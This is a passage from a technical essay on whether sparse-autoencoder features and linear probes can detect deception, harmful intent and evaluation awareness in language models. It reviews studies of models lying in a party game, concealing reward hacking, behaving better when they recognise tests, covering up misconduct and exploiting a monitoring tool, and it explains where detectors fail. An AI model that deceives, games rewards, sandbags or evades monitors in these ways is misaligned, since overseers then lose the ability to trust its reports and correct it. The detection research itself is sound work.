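Missing and incomplete features explain much of why high-scoring deception features are hard to find. With the scoring method unchanged, the number of high-level features doubled when Wang and colleagues changed only what the SAE reconstructed, and a usable refusal feature appeared when Kissane and colleagues changed only the training text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025), probes beat SAE features at recognising whether a question can be answered, which also suggests that SAE features are missing or incomplete.

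None of this explains the bias found in perfect detectors. The ImageNet test used no SAE features and still gave broad classes lower MS scores than their subclasses, and a lie detector loses points on a short excerpt however well the SAE learned the concept. For general concepts such as "animal", I think a low similarity score mostly reflects bias in the scoring rather than a poor feature. For deception in a per-token SAE trained on web text, a weak or missing feature is the more likely explanation, and the scoring bias would matter mainly once a better SAE had learned a good feature.

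The two problems can also make each other worse, because developers use scores to choose between SAE designs. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE had an average explanation score of 0.86 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.91 for BatchTopK, and 0.85 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.87. A developer who chose by that score would pick BatchTopK both times and lose the slow features that tracked prompt injections. Der and colleagues' matching task would also favour the per-token SAE. The chosen SAE would then contain few good abstract features, and their low scores would seem to confirm that such features are rare or muddled.

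No one has documented this risk in practice, and a score can also have the opposite effect, as Wang and colleagues' passage-level score may do. A developer could guard against the risk by also testing candidate SAEs on a few labelled abstract concepts, using passages that express the concept without the usual cue words and passages that contain the cue words but not the concept. An SAE that did well on explanation scores but failed this test would be a poor choice for finding deception.

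## Features labelled as deception, harmful intent or evaluation awareness

An SAE may learn a good feature for deception that doesn't help catch a deceptive model. The feature may be active only on text about deception, while an auditor needs one that is active when the model itself deceives someone. Either feature could be labelled "deception", and an auditor can't tell which one it is from a high monosemanticity score.

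### Talk of deception and acts of deception

The same gap exists for harmful intent and evaluation awareness.

| Concept | Text that talks about it | Case that an auditor needs to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | "The minister lied about the figures" | The model says that it ran the tests, though it knows it did not |
| Harmful intent | A news report about a poisoning | A polite question about doses from someone planning one |
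| Evaluation awareness | An article on how companies test AI systems | The model takes an email to be staged and doesn't mention it |

Lies tend not to mention lying. For example, "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a lie if the model has information that it skipped the tests, but the sentence contains no word about deceit. An honest confession such as "I lied about running the tests" does contain one.

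Suppose a feature is active on 95% of passages that discuss lying and on 1% of other passages. It does well on all three families of scores. Its examples are similar because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97 on texts labelled "about deception" or "not about deception". A judge who reads the explanation "discussion of lying and betrayal" can predict where the feature is active.

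We can now run the feature on 100 answers from a model that skipped the tests, 50 in which it lies about this and 50 in which it confesses. If the feature is active on 45 of the confessions and one of the lies, its balanced accuracy as a lie detector is ½ × (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its output would work on these answers, but the reversed detector would also flag nearly all honest answers about the weather as lies.

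The scores are correct for a feature that responds to talk of deception, because it does respond to one concept. The mistake is treating it as a feature for the act of deceiving. The biases described earlier make this mistake more likely, because a feature for deceiving may well score lower than one for talk of deception. If it did, a researcher who had both and kept the higher-scoring one would mistakenly discard the feature for deceiving.

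A feature may be active when a character in a novel lies to another character, which is deception but not the model's own. Researchers have to test whether the same feature is also active when the model lies to a user.

### The safety features of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known features with such labels come from a May 2024 search by Templeton and colleagues for safety-relevant features in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote a prompt related to a concept, listed the features most active on it, and read the features' automatically written labels. Because the top features often concerned punctuation or single words, the researchers also used sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on every prompt in a set but not on contrasting prompts. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good.

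The search found features for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Their strongest examples are mostly about people. The feature for treacherous turns is active on text about a buyer who changes course once a deal is complete and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The feature for biding time is active on text about film characters waiting for revenge. These examples fit the labels well, but they don't show whether the features are active when Claude deceives a user.

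The specificity ratings mentioned earlier don't settle this either. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to text further away |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating words, or related to text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

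The four features rated individually were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Their strong activations nearly always matched their descriptions. The deception features were not among them, but even a perfect rating would have left the main question open, because a feature for talk of secrecy would score a 3 on every passage about secret operations.

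The scale measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. An auditor also needs the feature to be active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity. They found this harder to measure and say the difficulty grows as features become more abstract. As a basic check, they used the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

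The researchers did test one abstract feature, for code errors, on real instances of its concept. It was active on a division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When they turned the feature up on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. So an SAE can learn a feature that responds to errors themselves and not just to talk of errors. This was easier to establish than it would be for lies, because anyone can run the code to see whether it fails.

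The same paper includes a small case study in which the model itself says something untrue. When the researchers asked it to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers say they might not have predicted the conflict feature's role, and a search for the label "deception" would not have found it. However, the case study covers only one prompt, and the model may not have represented its claim as false.

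Turning up the secrecy feature made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. A feature found mostly through talk of secrecy can therefore influence what the model does, but it may not be active when the model lies without such interference.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they caution that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety. Asking the model about itself, for example "How do you feel?", activated features for AI that escapes human control, but the researchers point out that a model might use such a feature while describing itself as harmless. They think the more interesting question is when the features become active.

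They also found that many features responded both to general discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, responded to discussions of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. They saw this as a reason for hope, because if deception features behave the same way, an SAE trained on text about deception might also detect deceptive acts.

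### Lying in a party game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested that hope with an adaptation of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. Each language model received a prewritten transcript that cast it as the secret Fascist Leader, who wins at once if elected president. The transcript stopped in the sixth round, with two players demanding to know the model's party. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. The model could admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

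This design solves part of the labelling problem, because the transcript establishes what is true and the model has read it. All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten trials.

The researchers then examined the internals of two models. For a Gemma 2 model, they searched a public set of SAEs for features whose automatically generated labels contained words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

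For Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 hand-picked features up and down, including many with labels about deception. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs to avoid politics. The model played the leader of the slugs and still claimed to be a snail. The steering tool seemed to work, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

The paper gives exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labelled as people falling for deception or trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

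The features were inactive, as one would expect if their labels described talk of deception. But the evidence is limited. Tests on 38 models show that the game produces lies, while the results about features come from only two of those models. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often each feature was active on lies and on comparable honest answers. Most models had only 2 to 30 trials, and some records were lost when a hosting service closed.

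DeLeeuw and colleagues also prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win, which they acknowledge rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. The prompt could affect which features activate, too. In a game that invites bluffing, a model may represent a false claim as a clever move rather than a betrayal. If so, a feature for betrayal would correctly stay inactive.

Steering tests whether a feature helps to cause lying, but a feature can detect lying without causing it. Suppressing such a feature wouldn't stop the lying. The model may also represent deception with several features, so that suppressing one leaves the others in place.

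DeLeeuw and colleagues report no monosemanticity scores for the features, so their study can't show whether the scores were misleading. It does show that a feature's label can't replace testing the feature on actual lies.

### Insider trading without labels

The same researchers got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts in which a model acting as a stock trader could profit from inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't carry it out, or did anything else, which they counted as refusal. Then they plotted the SAE activations for the trades and the refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in the SAEs for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

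DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that activations can carry useful information even where labelled features fail. That may be true, but the clusters separate trading from refusing rather than lying from honesty. These distinctions differ because a model can make an illegal trade openly, and one that refuses may have nothing to hide.

The features that differed most in the smaller model also have simpler explanations. Their labels include "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade contains an order with a quantity, while a refusal is likely to mention the rules. Features that detect these words would separate the two groups without representing anything about ethics or deceit.

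Each SAE has about 65,000 features, so with 149 prompts some features will differ between the groups by chance. The researchers picked the features with the largest differences and did not report testing them on new prompts.

### Concealment and confession

A comparison closer to deception comes from a "model organism", a model that Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators deliberately trained with a fault for others to study. The open version, built on Llama 3.3 70B, exploits biases in reward models, which are automated graders used in training, and conceals this when asked.

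Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* builds on an earlier comparison of 3,573 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer conceals the behaviour and the other confesses to it. Hoffend found 43 SAE features that were more active on the concealing answers. The comparison used a strict standard to limit chance findings, because with about 65,000 features and the usual threshold of one in twenty, more than 3,000 could appear to differ by luck alone.

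A feature can differ reliably between concealing and confessing answers and still be a poor detector of concealment. With this many answers, a feature could pass the strict threshold if its averages differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Such a feature would be more active on the concealing answer in only about 53% of pairs of one concealing and one confessing answer (assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal spread). The 43 features show that the activations contain information about concealment, but not that any single feature could reliably detect it.

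Hoffend then tracked four features through the training of the model organism. Each figure is a feature's average activation on answers that conceal minus its average on answers that confess.

| Feature | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054, praising the question to avoid answering | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
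| 6725, stock phrases about being an AI | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404, not clearly described | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634, not clearly described | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The texts were the same at every stage, so the changes must come from the model. The features for praise and stock phrases became useful for telling the answers apart only after the model learned to resist questioning. Hoffend points out that a detector built on the features that mattered early in training might therefore fail later.

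The descriptions refer to praising a question and reciting stock phrases. Both are ways of avoiding an answer, and honest assistants do them too. These features could get high monosemanticity scores because "praise for the question" is a clear, narrow concept, but using them to detect concealment would produce many false alarms in ordinary conversations.

The result has several limitations. The model organism read finished answers without the questions, so Hoffend didn't observe it concealing anything. He averaged the activations over each answer before applying the SAE, which may blur features that are active on only a few tokens, and used a test that ignores the pairing of the answers. The comparison was with confessions rather than ordinary answers from a model with nothing to confess. Even so, Hoffend started from behaviour, looked at the feature descriptions afterwards, and found relevant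 features that a search for "deception" might have missed.

### Jailbreak defences that depend on position

Starting from a model's behaviour can also mislead researchers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, often by wrapping a harmful request in harmless-looking material. CC-Delta, a defence developed by Assogba and colleagues (2026), compares a model's activations on a harmful request with and without such a wrapper. It selects the features that differ most on the words of the request and uses them to steer the model back towards refusing. Features selected this way may not detect harmful intent, even if steering with them leads the model to refuse.

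Lin and colleagues repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got 25 features. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero because they were active almost only on the first token of a plain request. In a wrapped prompt, the request comes later, so the features are inactive on it. They can therefore be used to distinguish plain requests from wrapped ones even if they carry no information about harm.

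The researchers then steered the model with different groups of features and tested it on 404 harmful requests, both plain and inside a kind of wrapper they had not used for selection. The table gives the share of requests the model resisted. The size of the push is the length of the vector they added to the activations.

| Steering | Size of push | Wrapped requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
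| None | 0 | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| The 21 position features | 2.04 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| The 4 content features | 2.40 | 0.504 | 0.954 |
| A random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| A random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The position features account for the improvement, and the content features contribute nothing. But about 30% of the position features' effect doesn't depend on what they represent, since a random push of the same size raised the figure by 0.119, compared with 0.400 for the position features. The position features also had a drawback, since the model resisted about 19 fewer of the 404 plain requests.

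A feature that responds only to the first token is about as monosemantic as a feature can be, because the description "the first token of the prompt" would predict its activity almost perfectly. These features could therefore score well on monosemanticity measures, and intervening on them could improve safety, even if they represent nothing about harm. A successful intervention doesn't confirm the description that led researchers to try it.

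The audit doesn't show that the SAE lacks a feature for harmful intent. Both versions of each prompt contain the same harmful request, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would be equally active on both. CC-Delta selects features whose activation differs between the versions, so it would leave that detector out. To find it, researchers would have to compare harmful requests with harmless ones in the same kind of wrapper.

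### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The strongest evidence that SAE features can help with such concepts comes from model developers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) investigates whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

The researchers began with four features that had become more active on tests of misalignment as training went on. These were labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the four features responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The researchers found six more features less systematically, for example by looking at which were active when the model said it was being tested. These included "lessons or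 tests from fate or God" and "living in a simulation or dream".

None of the ten labels mentions evaluation awareness. The features seem to represent things in ordinary text that resemble a test, such as fakes, fiction and trials sent by God. A search of the labels for "AI evaluation" could easily have missed them.

The researchers also made four directions without the SAE by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from those on a contrasting one (for example, one saying that a scenario is fictional and one saying it is real). They then inhibited each feature or direction in turn while the model worked through scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave.

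| Test | How often the unmodified model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios offering a chance to misbehave | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | at most a few per cent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the 100 scenarios, inhibiting any of the features or directions made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting most of them led to misaligned actions in at most 5% of cases, and inhibiting some led to none. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features equally strongly, which had less effect on how often the model mentioned tests and produced no misaligned actions. So the effect depended on which features they inhibited, although it was small and varied between tests.

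The "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the clearest effects in longer conversations with an automated auditor. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and could access real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

The features worked much less well as detectors. Anthropic tested the four features on 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. The features were modestly good at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among responses that didn't mention one, they were only slightly better than chance at separating good behaviour from bad.

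Each of these features would probably get a low labelled-concept score for "evaluation awareness", and the score would be fair. But a researcher who filtered by that score would have discarded features that affected the model's behaviour. A feature can contribute to a behaviour alongside other features without detecting it well by itself.

Anthropic also considers the explanation that a feature or direction mixes evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so that inhibiting it would make the model behave worse even if awareness played no part. The researchers think this is unlikely because the examples that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics, but they can't rule it out. A reliable monosemanticity measure would be useful, but it would have to detect a mixture of two abstract concepts, and MS can miss even a mixture of two concrete ones, herons and cacti.

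### Persona features and later audits

OpenAI's researchers found another influential set of features in 2025 while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, becomes broadly misaligned. They compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training, then steered the model with those whose activity had risen most. They called the feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made a normal model misaligned, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better.

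This is good evidence against a strict division between features that represent talk about a behaviour and features that influence the model's own behaviour. The SAE's clearest examples of the toxic persona were other people's words, yet the feature also helped to control how the model itself behaved. The deception features in the party game may have failed because of what they represented, not because features with examples from ordinary text are always useless for studying behaviour.

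Anthropic has since made this kind of analysis a regular part of its audits. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on covering up wrongdoing and on inhibiting evaluation awareness. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for deception, reward hacking (getting a high grade in training without doing the task as intended), evaluation awareness and distress.

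*White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during both episodes. In one, features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware triggers were also active while the model exploited a file-monitoring tool with a trick it called "sneaky".

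These features were active during real misconduct, while the deception features mostly stayed inactive when models lied about their party in the game. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an exploit can be recognized from its commands, while a lie about one's party looks like any other statement. The features for backdoors and malware may have responded to the commands rather than the wrongdoing. Researchers could check this by having the model run the same commands with permission.

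That audit measured evaluation awareness mainly with a tool that translates activations into text, not with SAE features. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, gives the share of turns in the audit conversations that showed each kind of sign of evaluation awareness.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
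| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Clear signs of test awareness in the activations were about six times as common as signs in the model's words (6.8% against 1.1%). In most of the turns where the model mentioned a test, the tool found no clear sign of awareness. The tool may miss cases, or the model may sometimes mention a test when there is little awareness of one in the activations that the tool reads.

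Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 also showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them.

### Whether monosemanticity scores helped to find them

All the published procedures for finding these features start with a behaviour or a concept and use it to narrow thousands or millions of features to a short list. None of them selects features by a monosemanticity score.

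A biased score therefore couldn't have kept researchers from finding these features. Automatic labels were a greater risk, because researchers used them to decide what each listed feature was about. A vague or misleading label could have led them to pass over a relevant feature, particularly if the explainer had seen only short excerpts.

These successes don't show that the scores are fair, either. Nobody seems to have published monosemanticity scores for the ten features from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or for the toxic persona feature. Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate them with existing methods and rank these features against the others in the same SAE. If most of them fell below the usual cut-offs, that would show filtering by score can discard features that matter for safety. It would not show that the scores are biased, since these features may also be mixtures.

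## What probes show about the same concepts

Researchers train linear probes directly on a model's activations, so a probe can show whether the model holds information about deception that no single SAE feature has captured.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for lies, researchers run the model on texts that people have labelled as lies or honest statements, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be higher for lies. The usual method, logistic regression, converts the sum into a probability:

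$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A mass-mean probe is simpler, since its weights are the average activations on lies minus the average on honest statements. If a model has two activations that average (3, 1) on lies and (1, 1) on honest statements, the weights are (2, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5. This is above 4, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, so the probe classifies the text as a lie.

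A probe is trained on labels for the concept being tested, whereas an SAE's encoder is trained to help reconstruct the activations. A probe should therefore usually do a little better than the best SAE feature, so only a large gap between them is very informative.

Even a large gap doesn't mean that any feature is faulty. Suppose an SAE has a perfect feature for each of ten equally common kinds of deception but none for deception in general. Each feature is active on a tenth of the deceptive texts and on no honest ones, so its AUC as a deception detector is 0.55. A probe can add up all ten and reach 1.0, because the features together contain the information needed to detect deception, even though no single feature should score highly for it.

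A probe may also succeed by using something that merely occurs alongside the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text, with an AUC of 0.975. When they ran it on millions of tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. In their dataset, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

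A failed probe also doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. The earlier toy model has two activations but three directions, for dogs, bridges and lies. A probe that reads along the lie direction gives a score of 1 to a text with only a lie of strength 1. If the text also contains a bridge of strength 2, the score drops to 0, the same as for a text with none of the three. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that superposition can make linear probes fail in this way on new combinations of concepts. It recommends sparse coding, which works out new strengths for each input instead of using fixed encoder weights. In the toy model, the smallest strengths that rebuild the activations are the correct ones: 0 for dogs, 2 for bridges and 1 for lies.

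### Single features against probes

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. They compared ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B with probes that used only a limited number of SAE features, usually 16 or 128. On average, the SAE probes did worse in all four conditions where the team had expected them to have an advantage: scarce training examples, unbalanced classes, noisy labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

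For some tasks, they also report how well the best single feature did. The table includes the tasks with a comparable figure for an ordinary probe, except news topics, where they suspect the feature was tracking text length.

| What the detector had to recognise | Best single feature (AUC) | Ordinary probe (AUC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
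| Clickbait | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.033 |
| Causality | 0.947 | 0.984 | 0.037 |
| Basketball players | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0.052 |
| Spam messages | 0.907 | 0.999 | 0.092 |
| Text written by ChatGPT | 0.816 | 0.975 | 0.159 |
| Headlines from the Trump presidency | 0.812 | 0.987 | 0.175 |
| Belief states | 0.638 | 0.985 | 0.347 |

The gap is smallest for a fixed phrase and largest for belief states, the concept closest to deception, as we would expect if SAEs work badly for abstract concepts. But causality is also abstract and relational, and its gap is smaller than the gap for basketball players. The best causality feature seems to respond to questions that begin with "Why?", so it may rely on an easy cue. Kantamneni and colleagues picked these features because they were interesting, not to compare abstract concepts with concrete ones, and nine tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

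The SAEs still contained the information about belief states. Probes that read 128 features scored at least 0.95 on that task, so the information was spread over several features, as it was for refusal.

A feature can score highly for a concept when it only detects a particular phrase. The "living room" feature had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because the feature was active on the English phrase and not on the French one.

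Two other features from the same study show how a score can be too low. One had an AUC of 0.989 for places in Italy, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An explanation score based on that description would probably be poor, even though the concept is concrete. The other feature detected ungrammatical sentences and had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences where it disagreed, the single feature did considerably better than the ordinary probe, which had presumably learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

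### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a concept closer to safety by training detectors for prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They made the task harder by attaching jailbreaks to some harmful requests and rewriting others to be innocent, for example by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent rewrites from those in training.

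An ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the final test. Single SAE features were much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that combined several features closed most of the gap on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe that read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lost about 0.04 to 0.05 AUC on the final test, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

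The SAE helped the researchers find a flaw in the data for the near-perfect probe. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because one of the best SAE features appeared to detect question marks. They fixed the data before training the final probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might also have learned to detect question marks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues think the gap probably has several causes. The SAE may have missed the relevant directions or learned them badly. Or the model may not represent "harmful intent" as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it.

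Marks argued in a reply to the post that even a flawless decomposition into understandable features might not give better probes, because the test is based on the assumption that classifiers generalise best when they use few concepts. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that almost matches the benchmark's concept of harmful intent. A feature could track the model's concept perfectly and still perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. *Position* (2025) concludes from the negative results that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones.

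### Whether the gap grows with abstraction

The newer comparisons give some support to a link with abstraction. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared a model's neurons with transcoders on 113 tasks. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The neurons did as well or better overall, and the transcoders did consistently better only at detecting two-word phrases, the most token-level tasks. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models form the information that probes use, and found less concentrated pathways for inferential concepts such as truthfulness. If the model spreads such a concept widely, a probe can combine the pieces in a way that a single feature can't.

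However, concrete concepts that have nothing to do with intentions or beliefs can also be spread across features. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in the model's estimate of a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the tests for that task.

The figures for single features may also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly was almost never the phrase in question, while for the transcoder features it was the right phrase 75.6% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that accuracy on such tasks stayed high even when core parts of the SAE were set at random and never trained. With tens of thousands of features to choose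 from, some will match a concept by chance. A small gap between the best feature and a probe is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

A larger gap for abstract concepts would suggest worse features, not biased scores. None of these comparisons includes monosemanticity scores, so we can't use them to find a feature that matches the probe but still scores low.

### Probes for deception

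*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. In one setting, a model acting as a stock trader chooses whether to report honestly that it used inside information. In a follow-up, a model that has already hidden its use of inside information must confirm that it used none. In a third setting, the model is told to sandbag, which means doing badly on some tasks on purpose. For one probe, the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as the answer, and read the activations at that point. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), this probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

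Later work on smaller models found that deception probes often fail on new kinds of lie. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on short role-playing scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study. It had an AUC of 0.874 on the follow-up confirmations, 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-playing probe used the wrong direction to read it.

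Moustafa and colleagues found larger failures in the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. They trained probes on general examples of lies and honest answers, then tested them on four kinds of lie. The last column shows a ceiling from probes trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on, using activations from the follow-up question.

| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe | Follow-up-question probe | Ceiling |
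|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to avoid helping with harm | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The follow-up method, which worked well for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, performed near or below chance here. An AUC of 0.13 means that the ordinary probe ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie in 87% of pairs. A detector can therefore be very informative about one kind of lie and still rank another kind as less deceptive than honest answers. Perhaps a false "I don't know how to do that" resembles an honest admission of ignorance.

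Moustafa and colleagues also found that probes on SAE features detected deception about as well as probes on ordinary activations. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because their probes could combine any number of features. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that the SAE probe was less accurate but easier to interpret, because it relied on a few strong features.

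Yoo and Skapars found signs that different lies have something in common inside the model, which they must if a single feature is to detect them all. They broke the role-playing activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Using labelled examples from each new setting, they picked about 8 to 15 components on which the role-playing probe transferred much better. Its AUC rose to 0.929 for trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging.

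They then had a language model pick components without seeing any examples from the new settings. It read the texts at both extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to hold for other kinds of deception. One highly rated component contrasted denial or deflection with giving details, while a low-rated one relied on an explicit "No". A probe on the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 for trading reports but only 0.662 for sandbagging. Written descriptions can therefore help find abstract directions, which is evidence against the idea that explanation methods can't detect them at all. But the model was told to give surface cues lower ratings, and the usual explanation scores don't include this correction.

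### Probes for evaluation awareness

Researchers usually train these probes on contrasting texts about testing and deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted the average activations in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. In one example, both texts ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and only the yes or no answer differs. Six training sets and 80 layers gave 480 probes, and the study kept the best one from each training set, judged on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method to compare models of different sizes.

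These training texts have the same problem as features for talk of deception. A model can answer "yes" to a question about evaluation, and so mention awareness of a test, without having recognised anything. Prompts from real tests avoid this problem, but benchmark questions have a recognisable layout. If 90% of the test prompts and only 10% of the ordinary prompts are multiple-choice questions, a detector for multiple choice would tell the two groups apart with 90% accuracy. If researchers rewrote the prompts so that half of each group were multiple choice, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

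*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used rewrites of this kind to separate format from context in Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that such probes may track layout and that their accuracy can give false confidence. Such a probe could transfer well from one benchmark to another and still fail on a realistic agent task, which has no benchmark layout. The study tested only linear probes on one fairly small model, so it doesn't show that models lack evaluation awareness.

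*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten probes for a model used to study unverbalized awareness of being tested. Four come from contrasts between evaluation and deployment prompts. The other six were trained on a base model's reasoning that explicitly mentioned being tested, with the first sentence of each mention as a positive example. The negative examples match those sentences in length and format, which removes some easy cues. But these six probes still learned from verbalized awareness, while an auditor needs them to detect awareness that doesn't appear in the model's text.

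### Deciding whether a model deceived

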